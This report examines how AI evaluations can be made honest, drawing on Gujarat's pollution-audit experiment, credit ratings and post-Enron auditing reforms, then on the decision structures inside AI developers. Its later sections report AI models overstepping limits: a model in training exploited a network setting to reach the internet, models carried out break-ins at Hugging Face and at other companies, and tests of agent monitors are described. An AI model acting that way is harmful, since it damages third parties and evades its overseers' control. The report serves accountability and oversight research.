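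*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that this system produced unreliable information. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the prices plants paid, auditors often could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

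Working with the regulator, the economists tested a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They chose 233 plants by lottery for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a plant could not refuse its auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, which was enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
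- Engineering colleges carried out backchecks, which are independent repeats of a sample of tests to see whether the first results were truthful. They repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

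Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. The economists could then compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups.

| Result near the end of the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
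| Backcheck readings for airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the backchecks found that 59% did. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported. The auditors seem to have made up figures that showed compliance without looking suspiciously good, rather than pay for measurements.

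The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported too many particle readings just below the limit. The improvement came from changing the incentives, not from more honest firms joining. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the whole experiment, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system than under the old one.

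Plants under the new system also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Truthful reports seem to have led the plants that risked the harshest penalties to pollute less.

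The new auditing system did nothing about plants that avoided audits. Each year, between 26% and 36% of plants in each group submitted no report. Some said they were exempt, some had closed, and others risked a penalty. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they called these figures far from definitive. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the people who checked them.

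### Which change made the difference?

The economists introduced all four changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. Raji and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that auditors are more accurate when a common pool pays them, but the experiment measured only the combined effect of the four changes.

Bonuses for accuracy began a year after the other changes, so they offer the most direct evidence about a single change. During the first year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system had been falling. When the bonuses began, it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, which suggests that auditors had still been underreporting. This evidence is weaker than that from the lottery, because something else could have changed at the same time.

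Tentative evidence also supports backchecks. When the colleges made surprise visits to plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had a reading checked there began to report more accurately, perhaps because they realised that those plants could be checked too.

Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little. Audit firms that earned more under the new system kept misreporting at plants under the old one, so the extra income did not make them honest in general. Without backchecks, an auditor could have taken the extra money and still invented the readings.

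The experiment did not estimate the separate effects of random assignment or pooled payment, so the argument for them is theoretical. In the earlier illustration, an auditor gained $1 million from a false report because the client would otherwise leave. If backchecks raised the chance of detection from one in 20 to one in five, the penalty needed to deter this would fall from $20 million to $5 million. If the client could neither choose nor dismiss its auditor, the auditor would have nothing to gain from a false report unless the client offered a bribe. But the auditor might still cut corners to save money, and backchecks are needed to catch that.

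The old system's failure also suggests that rotation, or replacing an auditor after a fixed period, doesn't remove the conflict by itself. Auditors in Gujarat already had to leave a plant after three years, and they misreported anyway. The plant still chose the next auditor, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors get work.

Gujarat adopted the main changes. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the experiment, the state's revised scheme of January 2015 provides for random assignment, set fees and rechecks by academic auditors. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also call for random assignment and bar auditors from checking their own earlier work. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and the tasks they list for auditors include audits assigned by a company, so it is unclear how much choice companies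 will keep. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address the conflict created by payment. It also reports that nearly half of the posts at state pollution regulators were vacant, which makes it less likely that anyone will act on a truthful audit.

### Who should pay for a credit rating?

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors once paid for these grades, but the large agencies later began to charge the companies that issue the bonds, and those companies want good grades.

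Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did so in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

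The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a category. It saved issuers about 0.1 percentage points in interest. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade, which suggests that the payment caused the increase. Comparing the agencies' ratings of the same bond also rules out a general improvement in borrowers' finances. The comparison does not show which agency was more accurate beforehand, because S&P might have been too strict.

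The conflict became more serious with complicated products such as collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). To create a CDO, a bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool, some safer than others. The bank wanted the agency to rate as many of these claims as possible AAA, the top grade. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often allowed more AAA claims than its own main model supported. It made larger adjustments when the model supported fewer AAA claims. The CDOs that received larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, so the agency's staff do not seem to have been using better information to correct the model.

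*The Credit Rating Crisis*, by Benmelech and Dlugosz, reports that more than 11,000 downgrades in 2007 and 2008 were of securities that had been rated AAA. CDO tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, which is only suggestive evidence that banks shopped for the most favourable agency. Duflo and colleagues cite a finding that, within one agency, the team monitoring existing CDOs judged them more accurately than the team rating new ones, which was closer to the business side. People with the same employer and similar expertise can therefore reach different answers when they face different commercial pressures.

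The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends having issuers pay for ratings. It argues that this gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and that even in the troubled mortgage markets, products with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years. That is a fair point about ranking, but an agency can rank products correctly and still grade them all too generously, as with banks' own estimates of risk.

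Rating agencies paid by investors also have a conflict of interest. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. Some investors must hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so they too gain from a generous grade. Having someone other than the examined company pay the evaluator therefore helps only if the new payer wants an accurate answer. Businesses that buy access to an AI model might prefer a lenient evaluator if a strict one would delay the product or restrict its uses.

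### What changed after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after overstating its profits by $1.5 billion. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned consulting fees from the company and feared losing a lucrative client. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which changed how auditors of listed companies work but still let those companies pay their auditors.

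The act stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also made an audit committee, composed of directors independent of the company's management, responsible for hiring the auditor. Executives therefore no longer formally choose who examines their figures, although the committee still represents the company. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the SEC, the federal securities regulator, spoke in favour of making companies change audit firms, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

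The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under the SEC. It inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. Pooled fees from listed companies and brokers fund the board, but audit firms are still paid by the companies they audit.

The effect of the whole act can't be measured as cleanly as the effect in the Gujarat experiment, because the act changed many things at once for all listed companies. Research on its separate parts suggests that inspection helps. Raji and colleagues cite a study that compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with others, mostly abroad, that it could not, and found that the inspected auditors did better work. Countries that kept the inspectors out may have differed in other ways, so inspection might not explain the whole difference.

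Some evidence also supports the restrictions on consulting. In one study, auditors did worse work when their clients were willing to buy other services from them in future. Another study found that the chance to sell other services did not reduce the quality of expert reports for takeover targets, so the effect may depend on the type of work.

The evidence on rotation is more mixed. A study of audit partner rotation found few benefits, but companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a change, which suggests that new partners noticed old mistakes. Long relationships seem to encourage leniency. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with a longer relationship with their rating agency had better ratings, allowing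 for their observable characteristics, but did not default less often. But an auditor who stays learns where a particular company is likely to make mistakes, and frequent rotation loses that knowledge.

The PCAOB is independent of the industry but vulnerable to political pressure, because the SEC appoints its board, can remove its members and approves its budget. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill with a provision that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The provision did not become law, and the PCAOB was still inspecting audit firms at the start of 2026.

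### Which remedies would work for AI?

A ban on evaluators selling other services to the developers they evaluate would be the easiest rule to apply to AI, because it does not depend on how evaluators measure danger. An evaluator that also hopes to sell a developer consulting, test questions or training data could lose more than its evaluation fee if its report is unwelcome. The rule matters now that Anthropic has invited evaluators from a consulting firm, Accenture. Its main drawback is that the few organisations with the right skills may need other work from developers to survive. They would then need enough evaluation work, at adequate pay, to replace the lost income.

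Pooled payment could provide that. A regulator could collect a levy from developers and pay evaluators at rates it sets in advance. But Gujarat's flat fee paid for a fixed list of measurements, whereas an AI evaluator can always run more tests. An evaluator on a flat fee would therefore gain by stopping early, just as a developer does. Paying evaluators for their time and requiring a minimum amount of work on each model would reduce that problem, although they might then work longer than necessary. Developers could reasonably object to funding work whose length and cost they cannot control.

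A pool that pays private AI evaluators would be unusual in the United States. Raji and colleagues list ten American schemes for third-party audits, from children's toys to nursing homes. In all six that use private auditors, the audited company chooses and pays them. In the other four, the regulator chooses public officials to do the audits. Gujarat's experience suggests, however, that a pool is practical.

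Random assignment would be limited by a shortage of evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but far fewer organisations can test whether an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon. Each specialty would need its own draw, and some draws might have only two or three candidates. Even a draw that small would prevent the developer from choosing its evaluator. If three evaluators each had a 10% chance of approving a dangerous model, a developer that could try all three would have a 27% chance of approval, compared with 10% under a random draw.

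A shortage of auditors weakens a regulator's ability to discipline them more than it weakens random assignment. In Gujarat, the regulator could drop a dishonest auditor because more auditors volunteered than the new system needed. If only two organisations could evaluate biological risks, a regulator would hesitate to exclude one. Evaluators and developers also recruit people with similar skills, so an evaluator's staff might avoid offending a possible future employer, even under random assignment.

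Changing evaluators frequently would work badly for AI. A new evaluator needs time to learn a developer's tools and records, and outside testers already get too little time before a launch. Each change also gives another organisation access to confidential information about unreleased models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where it is expensive to learn a client's business. An AI evaluator could serve a single term of, say, three years that the developer could neither shorten nor renew. The evaluator would then have time to learn, and no reason to please the developer in the hope of another contract. Its successor could work alongside it for the last few months.

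Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest of Gujarat's changes to copy. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the auditors and the colleges measured them by the same procedures. Accountants also have detailed common standards, although these leave room for judgment. But two honest AI evaluators can get different results because one is better at drawing out what a model can do, or because they used different tools or versions of the model. A regulator that paid evaluators for agreeing with each other would penalise one that found a danger the other had missed. It would also encourage both to use the most conventional methods.

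Some AI tests are easier to repeat than pollution measurements, because a factory's smoke changes from day to day, while an evaluator can ask an identical copy of a model the same questions many times. A regulator could use backchecks for tests with fixed questions and clear scoring, such as measuring how often a model refuses requests for dangerous information. For open-ended searches, the regulator could pay a bonus for each serious danger that a second evaluator confirmed. This would give evaluators a reason to keep looking, but they might favour dangers that are easy to confirm over those that matter most.

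None of these changes would help an evaluator that cannot see enough of the model. Raji and colleagues list ten schemes for third-party audits, and in all of them auditors have some way to obtain confidential information. Outside testers of AI have struggled to get it. Even with access, an evaluator can be misled if the company decides what to show. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of factory inspections in which the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information it received and the workers it interviewed. An evaluator with pooled funding would still depend on the developer's goodwill unless it had a right to demand records, staff interviews and versions of the model without the safeguards applied for the public.

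Gujarat's reform also relied on a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. If an AI developer can launch a model whatever the auditor's report concludes, as OpenAI could after SecureBio's tests, a more honest report will change the developer's behaviour only through publicity, liability or conscience.

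## How can a developer organise its evaluations so that bad results count?

A developer's own testers see far more of a model than outside auditors, but their findings matter only if they reach someone able and willing to stop a release. At Boeing, for example, one designated employee's question about MCAS never reached the FAA. A company can make such failures rarer by choosing carefully who runs the tests, who judges the results and who hears about them.

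### Who decides now

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership decides, as with GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. According to OpenAI's progress report on its voluntary commitments (2025), the committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns.

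OpenAI's directors also have an unusual duty to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' returns, when they make safety decisions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured this duty when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It was one of 20 concessions, and the most important according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). But executives make the first decision, and the directors can correct only the decisions they hear about.

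Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. Afterwards, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The decision needs the approval of the board and the trust only when Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

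Anthropic can release a new model between Risk Reports, but it must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If Anthropic uses a model only internally, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds below each dangerous level of ability. When a model reaches one, internal committees such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council review the company's response plan. The framework joins the councils' names with "and/or", so readers cannot tell which makes the final decision.

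These documents leave important matters open. Anthropic's policy sets no minimum testing time and has no rule on whom evaluators report to or how the company pays them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new framework better than the old one, but found that it does not specify how confident the company must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI's executives could therefore accept weak evidence and still comply with the framework.

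### Fixing the rules before the results are known

People who choose a threshold after seeing a result can choose one that the model passes. Medical researchers had a similar freedom before 2000, when they did not have to register in advance which outcome they would measure. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease, all funded by one American government institute, and found that 57% of those published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with 8% of those published later. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

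AI tests go out of date faster than medical ones, so it is harder to keep to a plan. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped requiring tests specified in advance and instead asked its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped some numerical rules, such as one on how much computing power to use for elicitation.

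Anthropic had just reviewed its compliance with the old rules and found small breaches. Anthropic (2026) still records on its policy page that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. The company judged the risk minimal. It doubled the interval between rounds to six months so that staff would not rush, which is a sensible reason, but the change also relaxed a rule the company had just broken.

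A company could keep most of the benefit of a fixed plan and still change its methods. It could file a dated plan before testing begins, then add tests at any time but drop one only if it gives a written reason before anyone has run that test on the new model. If failing any test counts against the model, adding tests cannot help a dangerous model pass, although it will cause more false alarms.

When a developer publishes a criterion in advance, readers can compare its later claims with the original wording. In February 2026, Anthropic undertook to build an internal system that could match all the outsiders it pays to find ways round its chemical and biological safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic itself judged whether the system was good enough.

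Someone also has to interpret the rules. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cyber. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intends. OpenAI conceded on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its safety framework. The company replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group critical of the companies,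 but she is right that no independent body could have settled the dispute before launch.

A numerical limit leaves less room for argument, but a company can still exempt a model from it. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later it released one that scored 71.9%, saying the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. A later model scored 49%. A score so close to the limit is suspicious, as the auditors' readings in Gujarat were, though it may be a coincidence.

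### When the penalty for an honest answer is too high

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, later said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments, but the judgments had become harder to make. When the company decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automating AI research, it acknowledged that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked.

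Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the promise. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the world may be less safe. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that its competitors have contained the risks and it has not yet matched them. It says it may also pause in other circumstances.

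The argument supports making a pause depend on what rivals do. But Anthropic decides whether the conditions hold, and the first applies only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead. Amodei has said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have that evidence.

Some critics also feel misled. One told Karnofsky, in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the old policy as an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. The change may matter beyond Anthropic, because 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic did, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

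Gallagher also charges that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to comply with California law, leaving its detailed promises legally unenforceable. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that this document has no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticisms with a list of costly decisions, including delaying Mythos and publishing extensive safety reports. According to Anthropic's policy, the separate document is meant to keep the main one focused on the worst risks. Similarly, OpenAI published a document in May on how its practices meet legal requirements, and said that its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them (OpenAI, 2026).

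Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research twice, in April and July. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if the overall pace of progress stays constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may continue, whereas it wants to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. This definition is coherent, but crossing the threshold can also oblige the company to have outsiders review a heavily redacted Risk Report, so a narrower definition postpones a check on Anthropic's judgment.

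Staff might be more honest about uncertain results if those results led to an outside review or two more weeks of testing, rather than an indefinite pause. The company could keep the pause for results that left little doubt.

### Keeping testers away from launch pressure

If an evaluator reports to the manager responsible for a launch, reporting a danger means disappointing their own boss. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro describes one defence, which is to have people outside the model's development team run the tests that inform release decisions. These evaluators share their general findings with the developers but keep the questions secret, so that the developers cannot train the model to pass.

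Testers in a separate department can still share the company's assumptions, so a developer can also appoint a team to look for flaws in its safety argument. Anthropic (2025) asked its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and the outside evaluator METR to review a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions. It published both reviews with the report.

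For its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model finished in 24 minutes and began by pointing out its own conflict of interest. A model can read far more than a person in that time. But Anthropic trained the reviewer and controlled its access, and the report was partly about whether Mythos 5 itself was safe.

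Banks and other large companies often organise their checks as "three lines of defence". In the first line, the people who build and sell a product manage its risks. In the second, specialists in risk and compliance set standards and challenge the first line's decisions. The third, internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board rather than to executives. Without internal audit, directors depend on executives for most of what they know about the executives' own decisions.

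The second line can fail even where it exists. JPMorgan's validators were part of it, and they approved the trading model that hid the bank's risk. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Jonas Schuett argues that a third line, internal audit, would give AI companies' boards a more accurate picture of risk. He concedes that it adds friction and that senior managers can capture it. Few auditors could judge whether a virology test is hard enough, but they could check that testers followed the plan they filed, recorded every run and passed on every failure.

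Anthropic has some of these elements. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, though not of whether its judgments were right. But its Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives complaints that the company has broken it. Under the three lines model, different people would do these jobs. The policy reduces the conflict by letting staff complain to another executive instead, and to a director if the complaint is about the officer.

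The way evaluators are paid can undermine a careful reporting structure. Under international standards adopted after the financial crisis, banks should pay risk-control staff independently of the businesses they check. AI companies have a further problem because they pay many employees partly in shares. An evaluator with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if news of a danger cut the price by 5%, even if her bonus did not depend on the model's launch. Anthropic is now listed, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), so its staff can see each day how bad news affects the value of their shares.

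Anthropic bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company, but its policy has no such rule for its own evaluators. The company could pay new evaluators entirely in cash. But experienced staff already own shares, and talented researchers might refuse a job that came without them.

### Getting bad news to the board and the public

Doubts about a technical result tend to disappear as it is repeatedly summarised. Written dissent prevents this if everyone who receives the recommendation also receives the objection. At Anthropic, staff criticisms of a draft Risk Report go to the two people who decide and then to the board and the trust, so directors can see which objections the executives overruled. Outsiders sometimes see the criticisms too. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal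 review and on passages the company had removed from the public report.

Anthropic also shares the full report with at least 200 employees, who might notice a misleading passage. If each had a 1% chance of objecting to one, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 would object, compared with 18% with 20 readers. The real benefit is smaller, because employees who see their colleagues stay silent may do the same. Before July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the full report. Anthropic said it restricted access because some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

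Employees who fear retaliation need a way to report problems without going through their managers. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of violations, promises to protect those who make them, and updates its board every quarter on all reports, whether or not it found them justified. It has also promised not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to agree not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned, which shows why such a promise is needed. It dropped the terms after press reports, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

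Publishing each change to a safety framework lets outsiders see when a company weakens it. In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand, and eight days later it applied that standard to a model for the first time. It said that the dangers the standard addressed did not depend on a few employees stealing the model. That may be right, but outsiders could notice the timing and question it only because Anthropic had published its change log.

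Outsiders have a harder time tracking failed tests and mistakes, because they learn only of those the company reveals. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that contractors had held 133 million chats with its models while its bioweapon filters were off. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi praised the company for revealing mistakes it did not have to disclose, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

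Companies have also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, saying that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 that April, saying that the model was not one of its most advanced. Each company decided for itself that the usual practice did not apply.

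A dispute over Google's Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer, was more serious. In February 2026, Google released an updated version that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. Gallagher says Google first told the Midas Project that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it, then added that further tests had confirmed it was safe. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that the update had been running on this newer model. If she is right, people used a new model for a week before Google published a safety report on it.

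### What the companies did when results were bad

In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its researchers raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The decision is weak evidence that OpenAI would sacrifice profit for safety. It is better evidence about how the company is organised, because employees found the problem before customers did and their concerns reached people with authority, who acted on them.

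However, it is less clear that any rule required OpenAI's executives to act. The Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability, and staying within instructions is not one of them, so the executives seem to have relied on their own judgment. Under the same arrangement, different executives, or the same ones under more financial pressure, could have approved the model.

OpenAI also interrupted training twice. In August, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20% to OpenAI's computing costs. On 20 September, a model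 in training exploited a faulty network setting to gain limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

The September pause is stronger evidence than the August one, which followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had detected that intrusion itself, so OpenAI could hardly have ignored it. In September, the model had reached only a public chatbot. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

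OpenAI has since proposed stricter checks in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's stated aspiration is for this to be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

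Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, and that Amodei said no safety incident prompted the delay. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new leading model for research on making future models more capable. The waiting period is a clear rule set in advance, but only insiders can tell whether the company keeps it.

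The companies' disclosures vary in quality. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Google disclosed in September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it, that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models when it reviewed 141,000 test runs, and announced them nine days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. That timing suggests companies look harder for their own failures after a rival's becomes public.

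Other evidence points the other way. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through safety tests of GPT-4o in one week in 2024. One employee told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on these claims. If the count is roughly right, most of the incidents led to no publicly visible pause.

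### Which safeguards can an outsider check?

Every internal safeguard depends on people the company can dismiss, reassign or outvote. Even a board may not be secure. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Within a week he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had voted against him had lost their seats. A safeguard is therefore worth more if outsiders can tell when the company has stopped using it.

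| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What outsiders can check now |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and test plans fixed in advance | Choosing a rule that the model passes | Published thresholds, but rarely the test plans |
| Testers outside the product team | Pressure from a manager with a launch date | Only the company's description |
| A separate challenge team | Shared assumptions | Its reviews, if the company publishes them |
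| Internal audit reporting to the board | Executives filtering what directors hear | Almost nothing |
| Pay not tied to launch | Evaluators who gain from a favourable result | Almost nothing |
| Written dissent | Doubts lost in summaries | Only what the company publishes or shows a reviewer |
| Protected reporting channels | Fear of retaliation | The written policy, and what former staff say |
| Publication of changes and failed tests | Quiet weakening and selective reporting | Changes to the policy, but not unreported failures |

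A company could make several of these easier to check without revealing secrets. Before testing begins, it could publish a cryptographic hash (a short code calculated from a text) of its test plan. Nobody can work out the plan from a well-made hash, but anyone who later receives the plan can recalculate the hash and see whether the company has changed even one word. The company could do the same with written dissents and the log of test runs, then show the originals to a regulator or auditor.

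A hash proves only that a document existed on a certain date. A company could file ten plans and later reveal only the one that suited its results, or run the tests privately before filing any plan. The regulator would therefore have to require a single plan for each model and compare its date with the computer records of when testing began.

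## What can evaluators placed inside an AI company see and publish?

An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator whose staff work inside the developer with continuing access to its internal systems. These staff could compare a test plan with the computer records, read an objection that executives overruled, or ask an engineer why a test run is missing from the log. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit evaluators from several outside organisations. They will see much more than earlier testers did, but the companies chose them and can still keep some of their findings from the public.

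### Why testing a finished model is not enough

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023. In January 2025, it argued that testing before release does not adequately manage the risks, because a model can be dangerous before its developer sells it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that no customer could use, and that its staff were already working with unreleased models. An outside tester who waited for a launch would have missed this period. Testing the finished model would also not have shown whether training had rewarded it for hiding mistakes, whether the software that monitors the company's AI agents worked, or whether employees had followed the safety framework.

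METR had worked inside companies before the autumn, on restrictive terms. In March 2026, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, explained how they used them, and then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed an ordinary confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR (2026) disclosed the approval requirement at the top of the post.

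### The Hugging Face investigation

The July break-in at Hugging Face gave outsiders their first chance to investigate a serious incident from inside the company responsible, OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had carried out the attack. By then, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

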